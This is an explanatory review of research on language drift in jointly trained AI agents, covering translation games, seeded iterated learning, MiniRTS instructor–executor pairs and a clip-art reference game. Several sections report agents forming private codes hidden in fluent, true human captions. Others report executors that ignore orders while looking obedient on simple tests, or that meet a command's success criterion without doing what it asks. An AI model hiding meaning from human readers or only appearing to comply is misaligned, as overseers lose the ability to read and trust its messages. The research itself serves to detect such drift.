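| "To" | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
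| Nouns | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verbs | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Adjectives | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Adding the language model restored the small grammatical words but hardly affected nouns and verbs, and it made adjectives rarer than they were under reward alone. The picture term improved every type of content word, even on talks without pictures. Much of the 9-point recovery in English BLEU may therefore come from better grammar.

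Some information also reached the German without appearing in the English. For a caption about an American football player in white and red, the speaker with the language-model term wrote "a player of white and red talking to a coach". The listener wrote *Fußballspieler* (football player), although the message does not name a sport and an English reader would have had to guess it. The listener may have learned that players in these captions usually play football, or the speaker's odd phrasing may have become a cue. This example is not enough to tell which.

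The benefit of the picture term is real but modest. Lee and colleagues ran each setting three times, and with WikiText103 the 2-point gain is about the size of the spread between runs (standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.91). Their significance test compared sentences from one typical run of each kind, so it reveals little about that spread. The stronger evidence is that English BLEU rose with all four language models they tried. But the choice of text mattered more than the pictures. A language model trained on image captions scored 25.05 without any picture term, better than WikiText103 with one. Captions are a narrow kind of English, and a model trained on them already favours sensible descriptions over merely grammatical ones.

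The constrained agents also produced better German than the agents trained on reward alone, so drifting from English was not necessary for success in this game. Reward alone seems to have led the speaker to a poor code, and keeping its messages close to English helped both agents learn.

### Seeded iterated learning

Rewarding a match with pictures requires pictures, but Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no further human data once the agents have learned English. It borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Learners who hear only a limited number of examples tend to pick up the regular patterns and lose the exceptions, so a language becomes more regular as it passes through many learners. Lu and colleagues wanted the same limit on examples to filter out the oddities that agents develop during a game. Their method, seeded iterated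 learning, starts with a pretrained speaker and listener, called the students, and repeats four steps.

1. Copy the students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task reward, for 4,000 updates in the translation game.
3. Have the teacher speaker translate French captions, and train the student speaker to imitate its English for 200 updates.
4. Freeze the student speaker, and train the student listener on its messages for 300 updates.

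Each new round starts from the students rather than the original pretrained agents, because Lu and colleagues found that resetting to the originals stopped the task score from improving. In a toy game with 3,125 possible objects, training the teachers for an intermediate length of time worked best. When training was shorter, the imitation step kept interrupting progress, and when it was longer, the teachers had already drifted by the time the students imitated them.

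Lu and colleagues tested the method in nearly the same French–English–German game, with newly trained agents. They added two measures to BLEU. The first is the average negative log-probability of the messages under a language model trained on captions, where lower means more fluent. The second is how often a fixed picture model, acting as the listener, picks the right photograph from 20 when given the English message. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time.

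| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-probability | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward alone | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Reward alone, capped length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Reward mixed with imitation of human text | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

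Seeded iterated learning gave the best German and the most fluent English, and it kept English BLEU at its starting level. Two checks suggest that the imitation step was responsible. In most rounds, the language model gave the student's English a higher probability than the English of the teacher it had just imitated. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and continued training with reward alone, English BLEU fell sharply while the German kept improving.

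The last column shows that the picture model was no better at finding the right photograph than before the game, although fluency improved. Mixing human text into the training, the supervised self-play described earlier, did slightly better on that measure, at a loss of less than a point in the German score. Seeded iterated learning reached German scores about 6 points higher than with a frozen speaker (22.02), although neither English BLEU nor the photograph test had improved. More regular wording could explain this, as could cues that only the trained listener uses, which neither measure was designed to find.

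A reader who can see the original may also judge the English differently from one who cannot. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations. Participants preferred seeded iterated learning to the agent before the game in 60 percent of comparisons when the French was visible, but preferred the earlier agent in 59 percent when it was hidden. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only a hint. Lu and colleagues suggest that the earlier agent wrote more grammatical English but translated captions less well. The preference for seeded iterated learning over reward alone was much clearer, at 88 percent with the French visible.

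The method inherits the pretrained speaker's errors. One human caption has a woman playing a song on "her violin", but the trained speaker produced "his violin". For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, it produced "a man that the datawall of the datad", because rare words still broke down into fragments. Lu and colleagues attribute the errors in meaning partly to the weak starting model and partly to the lack of anything like pictures.

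A consistent word swap could be a harder problem. If a teacher always wrote "punk" for "child", the student would learn "punk" as readily as any correct word, since it learns only from the teacher's sentences. The main protection is giving each teacher little time to develop such habits. Lu and colleagues did not test such a swap directly.

### Later work on the two remedies

Seeded iterated learning soon showed another weakness. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) measured the probability that the trained speaker assigned to human translations. This probability was much lower after seeded iterated learning than after supervised self-play, even though the speaker's own sentences looked fluent. As in the pattern described earlier, the model was consistent with itself but matched people poorly.

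Supervised self-play had a different problem, a sudden collapse in its English after about 150,000 training steps. Giving human text more weight only delayed the collapse. The human text came from talks and the game used captions, so Lu and colleagues suspected that the two training signals had begun to conflict. They found that the updates favoured by the reward and by the human text started to point in opposite directions just as the English collapsed, but this is a correlation, and they say the exact mechanism is unclear.

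Their solution was to combine the methods by training the teachers on both the reward and human text, while the students only imitated the teachers. This avoided the collapse, matched the German scores of both methods and ended with the highest English BLEU. It made human translations more probable than plain seeded iterated learning did, but less probable than supervised self-play did. A simpler combination, in which students imitate a mixture of human and teacher sentences, was unstable and needed careful tuning.

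Picture-based rewards have reappeared in image captioning, where they needed a separate reward for grammar, as they did in the translation game. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes captioning models trained on a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. A model trained on that score alone ended a caption about parked planes with "motion position area motionn". Adding a reward for grammar produced "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal" and substantially raised agreement with human captions. But a captioning model has no partner that learns alongside it, so these results do not show whether the reward would prevent a private code.

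More recently, Sullivan and Koller proved that, under their assumptions, any fixed limit on drift also limits the highest expected reward a model can reach. This does not contradict the finding that the constrained translators produced better German, because the theorem compares the best possible models within each limit, whereas Lee and colleagues compared the models that training found. Sullivan and Koller did not test either remedy.

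## A strategy game played with a fixed list of human instructions

The translating agents could string together any words, so some of their drift showed up as broken English. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) prevented this in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* by limiting their speaker, the instructor, to 500 sentences that people had written, such as "Build a workshop." Its partner, the executor, controlled the pieces in a strategy game. Every message stayed human English throughout training, and only its meaning for the pair could change. Meanings did change when the agents were trained to win, and the executor often produced a different unit from the one named in the order.

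### MiniRTS and its human players

In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) built MiniRTS, a strategy game similar to StarCraft but simpler. A player mines minerals with peasants, constructs buildings, trains units in them and tries to destroy the enemy's base, while seeing only part of the map. The fighting units work like rock, paper, scissors, with swordmen strong against spearmen, spearmen against cavalry, and cavalry against swordmen.

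To collect instructions, Hu and colleagues had two people play one side together against a program. The instructor wrote orders in free text but could not control the units. The executor moved the units, and their job was to carry out the orders, not to win. Instructors could warn an executor who strayed from an order, and during recruitment a script checked that people told to "build a barrack" built one. The team collected 76,045 pairs of instructions and actions from 5,392 games, or about 14 instructions per game. Most wordings were unique, but short orders often recurred, such as "Attack." (527 times) and "Send all peasants to mine." (471 times).

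Jacob and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent instructions to study changes in meaning without changes in grammar. None of the 500 is bad English, so a fluency score measures little here. It can change only if the instructor starts to favour some of the sentences over others.

### From obeying to winning

Both agents first learned by imitation from the human games. At each step the instructor gets the state of the game and picks an instruction. The executor gets the state and the recent instructions and picks an action for every unit. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained this way mostly gave and followed orders as a person plausibly would. But the executor sometimes acted without an order, and the instructor sometimes called for an attack with a unit it did not have.

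Jacob and colleagues then trained the two agents jointly on game outcomes, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. This changed the executor's job, because people in that role were supposed to follow even bad orders, while the trained executor earned no reward for obedience itself. Against a pool of simple programs, the pair's win rate rose from 30.3 percent after imitation to 65.7 percent after 15,000 games of joint training.

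Their remedy, multitask training, used three versions of the game at once. The versions differed in how much damage each unit did to the others. Each version had its own instructor, but all three instructors shared one executor. Under the original rules, the multitask pair won 76.5 percent of its games.

### A table of orders against actions

To see what the words had come to mean, Jacob and colleagues gave each executor randomly chosen instructions. They kept the cases where the instruction contained "create", "build", "train" or "make" with the name of a unit, and the executor trained a unit of any kind. For each unit named, they calculated how often the executor trained each kind of unit. An invented table with three units shows the idea.

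| Order names | Trains swordman | Trains spearman | Trains archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swordman | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Archer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the cases where the executor followed the order. The other cells hold the mismatches, which add up to 0.6 here. Lu and colleagues had used this kind of table for their toy game, where a language without drift gives ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

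In MiniRTS, this off-diagonal sum was 2.98 for the jointly trained executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. There is one row for each of the game's seven kinds of unit, so, averaged over the kinds, the jointly trained executor produced the wrong unit 43 percent of the time and the multitask one 28 percent. An executor that ignored orders would have the same probabilities in every row, and its sum would be 6. So the jointly trained executor was still responding to the words, but not reliably in their English sense.

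Some of the mismatch may not be drift. If an order calls for a dragon and the side has no workshop to make one, an executor that trains a peasant adds to the off-diagonal sum without misreading the order. The executor also uses the last five instructions, so it may be finishing an earlier one. Jacob and colleagues don't report the sum for the executor before reinforcement learning, which would have shown how much mismatch was already there. These problems affected both trained executors, so the difference between 2.98 and 1.98 is better evidence than either number alone.

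Some kinds of private code would not show up in the table. The hundred most common human instructions include "Build a dragon", "Make a dragon", "Create a dragon", "Build dragon" and "Make dragon". A pair could use the choice among these five to signal when to attack, much as a speaker can signal through its choice among true captions. The executor would still train a dragon each time, and the table groups all five under "dragon". The table also leaves out orders such as "Retreat".

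### Why "swordman" moved towards spearman

Some words shifted more than others. Jacob and colleagues single out "swordman", whose meaning moved towards "spearman". They suggest that spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that accidentally misread the order did unexpectedly well. Training on wins would then reinforce the mistake, much as reward may have spread "punk" in the translation game. Unlike "punk", which was only as good a label as "child", this misreading may have improved play by replacing a mediocre order with a better one.

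The explanation is a hypothesis that Jacob and colleagues did not test, and the damage rules don't obviously support it. Under the original rules, swordmen and spearmen are each strong against one unit type and weak against another, and swordmen have the advantage over spearmen. If spearmen are stronger, their strength must come from something else, such as their health or speed. The table gives the damage multipliers for the original game and for the two variants, B and C, that the multitask executor also played.

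| Rules | Attacker | vs. swordman | vs. spearman | vs. cavalry | vs. archer | vs. dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Swordman | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Original | Spearman | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | Swordman | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | Spearman | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | Swordman | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | Spearman | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

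In variant B, swordmen can attack dragons but spearmen cannot. Variant C swaps the two units' multipliers. So misreading an order can help under one set of rules and lose games under another, and the shared executor has to interpret orders the same way under all three. Each instructor can learn which unit to ask for under its own rules, so the safest arrangement is for the executor to train the unit named in the order.

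### Changing partners

Jacob and colleagues also tested the executors with instructors they had not trained with. One was the original imitation-trained instructor, which uses the words as the human players did. The others had learned from reward on variants D, E and F, which neither executor had played.

The multitask executor had an advantage in this comparison because it played 45,000 games, 15,000 under each of three sets of rules, while the jointly trained executor played 15,000 in all. Jacob and colleagues also report a jointly trained executor that played 45,000 games.

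| Instructor | Joint, 15,000 games | Joint, 45,000 games | Multitask, 45,000 games in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, original rules | 65.7% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Imitation-trained, original rules | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Tuned on variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Tuned on variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Tuned on variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

With the imitation-trained instructor, the multitask executor won 60.7 percent of games and the jointly trained one won 48.4 percent. The apparent benefit of multitask training shrinks from 12.3 points to 1.5 when the totals are equal, and a 1.5-point difference is within the range of chance for samples of 2,000 games. On the unfamiliar variants, the multitask executor keeps a lead of 2 to 4 points, which is probably real but small.

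The fall from the first row to the second is more informative. The jointly trained executor with 45,000 games lost nearly 28 points when it switched to the imitation-trained instructor, and the multitask executor lost about 16. Extra practice made the jointly trained agents much better together, but little of that improvement carried over to a new partner. Private meanings would produce this pattern, but so would a better strategy, because an instructor that has learned to win also chooses better instructions than one that copies people. The test cannot separate these two explanations. The jointly trained instructor also had three times as much practice under the original rules as the multitask one.

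Despite this fall, the executors were still useful to instructors they had not trained with. Even the jointly trained executor with the least practice won 48.4 percent of games with the imitation-trained instructor, compared with 30.3 percent for the original imitation-trained pair. Its drift was only partial, and it had also become a better player.

The instructions mattered to the multitask executor. On variant D, it won 88.3 percent of games with the instructor tuned for that variant but 33.2 percent with an instructor that chose at random. Jacob and colleagues do not report this comparison for the jointly trained executor.

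### Two buttons and two messages

Jacob and colleagues also worked out when drift happens in the smallest possible signalling game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square, equally often, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

Each agent has a single parameter. θ_I is the probability that the instructor names the right button, and θ_E is the probability that the executor pushes the button named. They push the right button if both follow English or if both reverse it, so the probability of success is

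P = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

Training adjusts both parameters to increase J = P/2. (The half only sets the unit of time.) The slopes are

∂J/∂θ_I = θ_E − ½ and ∂J/∂θ_E = θ_I − ½.

Each agent thus moves towards English if its partner is more often right than wrong by English standards, and away from it otherwise. To keep the result from depending on the size of the training steps, Jacob and colleagues let the steps shrink to zero. The parameters then change smoothly, each at a rate equal to its slope, a process called gradient flow. The derivation has three steps.

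1. Let S = θ_I + θ_E − 1. Adding the two rates gives dS/dt = S, so S(t) = S(0)eᵗ.
2. Let D = θ_E − θ_I. Subtracting them gives dD/dt = −D, so D(t) = D(0)e⁻ᵗ.
3. Since θ_E = ½ + ½(S + D), it follows that θ_E(t) = ½ + ½[S(0)eᵗ + D(0)e⁻ᵗ].

The difference between the two agents' parameters shrinks to zero, while their sum moves further from 1 in whichever direction it started. By Proposition 1, if θ_I + θ_E is less than 1 at the start, both parameters end at 0, and "push red" comes to mean blue. If the sum is more than 1, both end at 1, and "push red" means red, as in English.

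Suppose that the instructor starts at 0.2 and the executor at 0.7. The executor understands English fairly well, but the sum is 0.9. Here S(0) = −0.1 and D(0) = 0.5, so

θ_E(t) = 0.5 − 0.05eᵗ + 0.25e⁻ᵗ.

This falls to ½ when 0.05eᵗ = 0.25e⁻ᵗ, or e²ᵗ = 5. The meaning of "push red" therefore flips at t = ½ ln 5, or about 0.80.

| Time | Instructor, θ_I | Executor, θ_E | Right button |
|---|---|---|---|
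| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 38% |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 46% |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 77% |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At first the instructor moves towards English, because the executor still mostly follows the English meanings. But the instructor is further from ½, so it changes the executor faster than the executor changes it, and the executor crosses ½ first. The success rate rises throughout, from 38 to 100 percent, so the reward alone would not show when the meaning flipped.

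An executor that starts above ½ drifts only if its instructor starts well below ½, meaning it names the wrong button more often than the right one. If θ_I is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, and θ_E anywhere between ½ and 1, the executor drifts a quarter of the time. An instructor that has learned from people can start below ½ because the right button is the one that earns the reward, and people do not always ask for the winning move. If human players ordered swordmen when spearmen would have won, an instructor that copied them would start below ½ for that order.

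### Why opposed tasks protect the meaning

In the multitask version, a second instructor plays the same game with the rewards reversed, so that the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. Both instructors send their messages to the same executor. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that each instructor sends "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square. That is the right message for the first instructor and the wrong one for the second. Training now increases the average over the two tasks, which gives

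dθ₁/dt = ½(θ_E − ½), dθ₂/dt = −½(θ_E − ½), dθ_E/dt = ½(θ₁ − θ₂).

If the two instructors start at the same point, θ₁ − θ₂ is zero and the executor does not move at first. Suppose that both start at 0.2. The first instructor usually names the wrong button, which pushes the executor to reverse the words. The second usually names the right one, which pushes the executor equally hard to keep them. The instructors do move, however. As long as the executor follows English more often than not, each instructor does better by asking for the button it needs, so θ₁ rises and θ₂ falls. That makes their difference positive, and from then on the executor gains by following English more closely. The solution is

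θ_E(t) = ½ + (θ_E(0) − ½) cosh(t/√2),

until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is never less than 1, so an executor that starts above ½ only moves further above it. This is Proposition 2, which rules out drift for such an executor wherever the two instructors start, provided that they start together. In the worked example, θ_E is 0.73 at t = 0.80, the moment when the executor with one instructor lost the English meaning.

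The executor could not adapt to both instructors' initial habits, so the instructors had to adapt to it. By the end, all three agents used English and succeeded every time. Keeping the English meaning did not reduce reward here, whereas in Sullivan and Koller's theorem a limit on drift also limits reward.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof applies only if the instructors start at the same point. In the same equations, an executor that starts above ½ still drifts if θ₂ initially exceeds θ₁ by more than √2 (θ_E − ½). For an executor that starts at 0.7, this threshold is about 0.28, so instructors starting at θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 0.6 would reverse how it interprets the words. MiniRTS meets the condition because all the instructors begin as copies of the imitation-trained one. But the game variants are not exact opposites, so the initial pressures on the executor may not cancel out.

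Giving each agent only one parameter is a heavier restriction. An executor that reverses "push red" must also reverse "push blue", and it cannot ignore the message or treat two messages as meaning the same thing. In MiniRTS, the meaning of "swordman" can drift towards spearman while the meaning of "spearman" stays the same. The MiniRTS executor also sees the game state, whereas the executor in the theorem sees only the message. Jacob and colleagues call these one-parameter policies the simplest possible and leave the general case open. In the real game, multitask training reduced the mismatch by a third.

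### Drift and disobedience

An executor that can see the game can also ignore its orders and choose its own moves. Xu, Wang and Wu studied this in MiniRTS in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one executor on human play and then trained it to win, giving it no orders during the second stage. A second executor learned to follow orders purely by imitation. A third used their own method, RED, which alternates between training the agent to win and having it imitate human games and its own victories. They then gave all three executors orders that varied widely in quality.

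| Executor | Expert orders | Random orders | Deliberately bad orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on wins | 89.3% | 53.3% | 15.9% |
| Imitation only | 78.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% |
| RED | 92.6% | 29.8% | 0.9% |

An obedient executor should lose when its orders are bad. The one trained on wins did nearly as well with random orders as with none (57.5 percent), so it was largely ignoring them. But when Xu and colleagues ordered it to build swordmen at the start of a game, it did so 95.2 percent of the time, so a test that used only simple orders in quiet positions would have made it look obedient.

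This was not drift in Jacob and colleagues' sense, because the executor had no instructor to adapt to while it trained on wins. The result is similar for someone giving orders, though, and people did not spot it easily. Thirty students played with four executors and ranked them by how well they followed commands (1 was best). RED's average rank was 2.3, and the executor trained on wins averaged 2.8. All four were ranked first about equally often, possibly because students favoured whichever one they had tried first.

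An executor can also do what an order says without the order having any effect. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained an executor for a similar game with 16 fixed commands, each with a measurable criterion for success. By the end of training, the success rates for all 16 were at or near the 80 percent target. The researchers then replayed games from the same position with one command changed. Switching to HEAVY or RANGED changed every new fighting unit to the requested type. Switching to OFFENSE did not move the army forward, although the executor had met that command's criterion 79 percent of the time. In training, OFFENSE was available only once there was an army, when the criterion was easy to meet anyway.

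Leenders and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure obedience by changing the command while keeping the position the same. The table of orders against actions comes close to this, because random orders reach the executor in roughly similar positions whichever unit they name. If the words made no difference, the table's rows would look alike.

*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) is a recent example of the same arrangement of agents. One part selects a sentence from a set of written tips, another acts on it for several steps, and both learn together from reward. Zhang and colleagues present the visible choice of sentence as an aid to interpretation. It helps only if the acting part interprets the sentence roughly as a reader would, and Jacob and colleagues' results give some reason to check this.

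Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can fail the check in a simpler way. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) told robot policies to pick up a different object from the one they usually handled in a scene, with both in view. All the policies mostly went for the usual object. The researchers could accurately tell from the policies' internal activity which object had been requested, so the policies had encoded the new instruction, but it rarely determined what the robot picked up.

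## An image game played with true human captions

Jacob and colleagues' instructor could send only sentences that people had written, but it could still send a bad order. In one experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues limited their speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. The trained partner still came to understand the messages better than people did, which is the main evidence that pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds.

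### Two scenes and three listeners

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 clip-art scenes with about six human captions each. The speaker sees the target and a distractor, the picture the listener should not choose. Lazaridou and colleagues made an easy and a difficult test set, each with 1,000 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in a pair look more alike in the difficult set, and all the results below come from that set.

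People first played both roles, with the speaker limited to existing captions of the target. When the speaker picked a caption at random without seeing the distractor, the listener chose correctly in 81 percent of rounds. This rose to 97 percent when the speaker could see both pictures and choose a caption to fit. Each percentage comes from only 50 rounds, but well-chosen captions seem to be enough to play the game almost perfectly.

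A machine listener converts the message and the two pictures into vectors (lists of numbers) and picks the picture whose vector has the larger dot product with the message's. After every round, the joint listener is told which picture was the target and adjusts its weights to make choosing it more likely. The fixed listener trained beforehand with a simple program that sends the target caption that shares the fewest words with the distractor's captions.

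Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 judgements from human listeners for each speaker. They mixed messages from several speakers in each session so that people would not get used to one speaker's habits.

### Ways of adding reward to a captioner

Nearly all the speakers contain an image captioner that learned from human captions and sees only the target, so its captions can easily be true of the distractor too. Reward is supposed to make the captions more useful, and the speakers differ in what the reward can change.

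Fine-tuning continues to train the captioner on reward alone, with or without a KL penalty. The speaker still sees only the target, so it can learn what kinds of detail tend to help but cannot compare the two pictures. Multi-task training keeps up the captioning lessons during the game by minimising

L = L_reward + λ L_caption,

with λ set to 0.1 or 1. Both methods change the captioner's own weights.

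Reranking leaves those weights alone. The frozen captioner draws 20 captions for the target, and the reward teaches a separate part of the speaker, the reranker, which of them to send. The reranker sees both pictures. In the product-of-experts version, it sends caption *s* with probability

π(*s*) ∝ f(*s*, target, distractor) × p(*s* | target)^λ,

where f is a learned score, p is the captioner's probability and λ is 0 or 1. The noisy-channel version replaces f with a prediction of the listener's choice:

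π(*s*) ∝ q(target | *s*, both pictures) × p(*s* | target).

To compute q, the speaker compares the caption with each picture separately and estimates how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading it.

### Better with partners, worse with people

The table gives the percentage of correct choices after each speaker trained with its own joint listener. The speaker in the first row never saw English and made up its own code from 100 symbols.

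| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own symbols, reward only | 98 | – | 50 |
| Captioner, no reward | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 82 | 63 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 94 | 71 | 71 |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 90 | 69 | 69 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92 | 81 | 81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91 | 83 | 78 |
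| Noisy channel | 83 | 84 | 86 |

The multi-task speaker with λ = 0.1 succeeded 94 percent of the time with its partner and 71 percent with people. The plain captioner, which never received a reward, did 7 to 16 percentage points better with people than the fine-tuned and multi-task speakers, so training for success in the game made messages less useful to people. With 400 judgements per speaker, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so even the smallest difference is probably not due to chance.

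The KL penalty raised people's success with the fine-tuned speaker from 62 to 69 percent. A tenfold increase in the weight on captioning made the multi-task speaker's messages much more fluent but did not improve people's success with it.

The difference between the joint listener's score and people's score, used as a proxy for pragmatic drift, probably understates the drift. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested speakers that send human captions and have no weights to train, so they cannot adapt to a listener. When the caption was chosen at random, the joint listener scored 74 percent and people scored 81 percent. With the program that avoids shared words, the scores were 73 and 87 percent. People are better than this network at matching human captions to scenes. So if a joint listener trained with its speaker only equals people's score, it may already be relying on something that people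 cannot see in the message.

### Which scores predicted human success

Besides the fluency score log p(*m*) and the picture-conditioned score log p(*m* | *i*), Lazaridou and colleagues measured how many of a message's words and three-word sequences also occur in the human captions of the target. For each of nine speakers, they then tested whether each score differed between the messages people got right and those they got wrong.

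| Score | Speakers for which it predicted human success |
|---|---|
| Fluency, log p(*m*) | 3 of 9 |
| Fit with the target, log p(*m* \| *i*) | 0 of 9 |
| Words shared with human captions | 6 of 9 |
| Three-word runs shared with human captions | 5 of 9 |

Fluency did predict people's success for both multi-task speakers and for the product-of-experts reranker with λ = 0. One multi-task speaker wrote messages like "mike is jenny on the the tent", and a fluency score can separate such messages from its normal sentences. The score probably varied less, and so was less useful for predicting success, when a speaker's messages were all fairly fluent, like the plain captioner's, or nearly all broken, like those of the speaker fine-tuned without a penalty.

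Average fluency is a poor guide for choosing between speakers. The multi-task speaker with λ = 1 and the product-of-experts reranker with λ = 0 had similar average fluency (−10.68 and −10.18), but people succeeded 69 percent of the time with the first and 81 percent with the second. The plain captioner was more fluent than the noisy-channel reranker (−8.63 against −10.02), but people succeeded 8 percentage points less often with it.

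The failure of log p(*m* | *i*) is more surprising, since this score depends on the target picture. Like the other scores, though, it is not affected by the distractor.

### Nothing but true captions

All the speakers so far could make mistakes in English or about the picture, which might explain some of the gap between partners and people. To rule out such mistakes, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioner's samples with human captions of the target, up to five per picture, and gave these to the product-of-experts reranker. The speaker only chose which caption to send. As explained earlier, that choice can carry information beyond the caption's meaning.

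They trained three versions, which differed in whether the agents' ResNets were trained on the game. Each agent uses its ResNet, a network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, to turn a picture into numbers. The first version kept both ResNets frozen, the second trained only the speaker's, and the third trained both. The joint listener learned to interpret messages in all three.

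| Vision networks trained on the game | Joint listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Speaker's | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Both agents' | 96% | 88% | +8 |

As training changed more parts of the two agents, they understood each other better, but people understood the speaker slightly less well. The word-overlap scores, which were the best predictors in the earlier comparison, would be perfect in every row because each message is one of the human captions.

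In this experiment the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" for a pair of scenes in which Mike had a hat in both. The listener's dot product suggests how it could still have chosen correctly. Suppose that a picture's vector has one number for Mike's hat and one for brightness, and that the listener has come to represent the message as 1 for the hat and −0.2 for brightness. (All these numbers are invented.)

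| Picture | Hat | Brightness | Dot product with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Distractor with a hat | 1 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Distractor without a hat | 0 | 0.7 | −0.14 |

When only the target has the hat, the listener picks the target, as any reader of English would. The brightness term affects the choice only when the hat doesn't distinguish the pictures, and then the listener favours the darker one. If the speaker has learned to send this caption mainly when the target is darker, the pair will do better than chance in these cases, even though a person couldn't tell from the caption which picture was the target.

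Unlike the replacement of "child" by "punk", a private meaning of this sort adds to the English one. It is harder to notice because the sentence still works normally whenever its English meaning distinguishes the pictures. Training the ResNets may help such a code to form, because overall brightness is of little use in a network built to recognise objects until the game rewards using it.

### How much a four-point drop shows

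People's success fell from 92 to 88 percent. If the 400 judgements per speaker apply to this experiment too, and are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08/400 + 0.88 × 0.12/400) ≈ 0.021.

The drop is then 1.9 standard errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 8 points. Lazaridou and colleagues also give 93 percent in their main results for what seems to be the same starting speaker. With that figure, the drop would be 2.4 standard errors. Because a one-point difference determines whether the drop passes the usual threshold for significance, it isn't firm evidence that people lost anything.

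There is much stronger evidence that the partner gained something people did not. If the joint listener's scores come from all 1,000 difficult pairs, its rise from 88 to 96 percent is nearly seven standard errors. The partner's score minus people's went from −4 to +8 points, a change of 12 points with a standard error of about 2.4. These standard errors cover only the sampling of rounds, since there is no figure for how much the results vary between training runs.

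Part of the gain might have come from better vision rather than a code. The ResNets learned from photographs, and the game uses clip art, so training them might have helped the agents see the scenes. Two people reached 97 percent with honest captions, so a score of 96 percent does not require a code. But a speaker that sees better should choose better captions, and those would have helped people too. Better vision in the listener alone could explain the final rise from 92 to 96 percent, but not the earlier rise, when the listener's ResNet was frozen.

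A more direct test would use only rounds where the chosen caption is true of both pictures. A reader of English could only guess in those rounds, so a partner that was right 80 percent of the time would have to be using something other than the caption's English meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues describe one such round but do not count the others.

The private part of the code was also small compared with the English part. People chose the right picture 88 percent of the time with captions from the fully trained pair's speaker and 81 percent of the time with true captions chosen at random, so the speaker was still mostly choosing captions that would help anyone.

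### Pacts between people

People form private conventions too, and this usually worries nobody. Lazaridou and colleagues compare the agents' habits to "conceptual pacts", a term from a 1996 paper by the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark for agreements between two speakers about how to think of something and what to call it. For example, two people who have to describe the same odd shape repeatedly soon replace a long description with a nickname.

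Outsiders can often follow these nicknames. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of games in which people described 12 abstract shapes to one another over six rounds. Newcomers who read single exchanges picked the right shape 62 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing. In an older experiment they cite, overhearers could often identify the target even when the speakers were trying to hide it.

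In ten games that Boyce and colleagues selected for their strong private conventions, the original participants still did better than outsiders who read the whole game in order, with about four times the odds of choosing correctly. The fully trained artificial partner chose correctly 96 percent of the time and a person 88 percent, so the partner's odds were 3.3 times the person's. The two games are too different to compare closely, but the agents' code does not look unusually hard for outsiders to understand.

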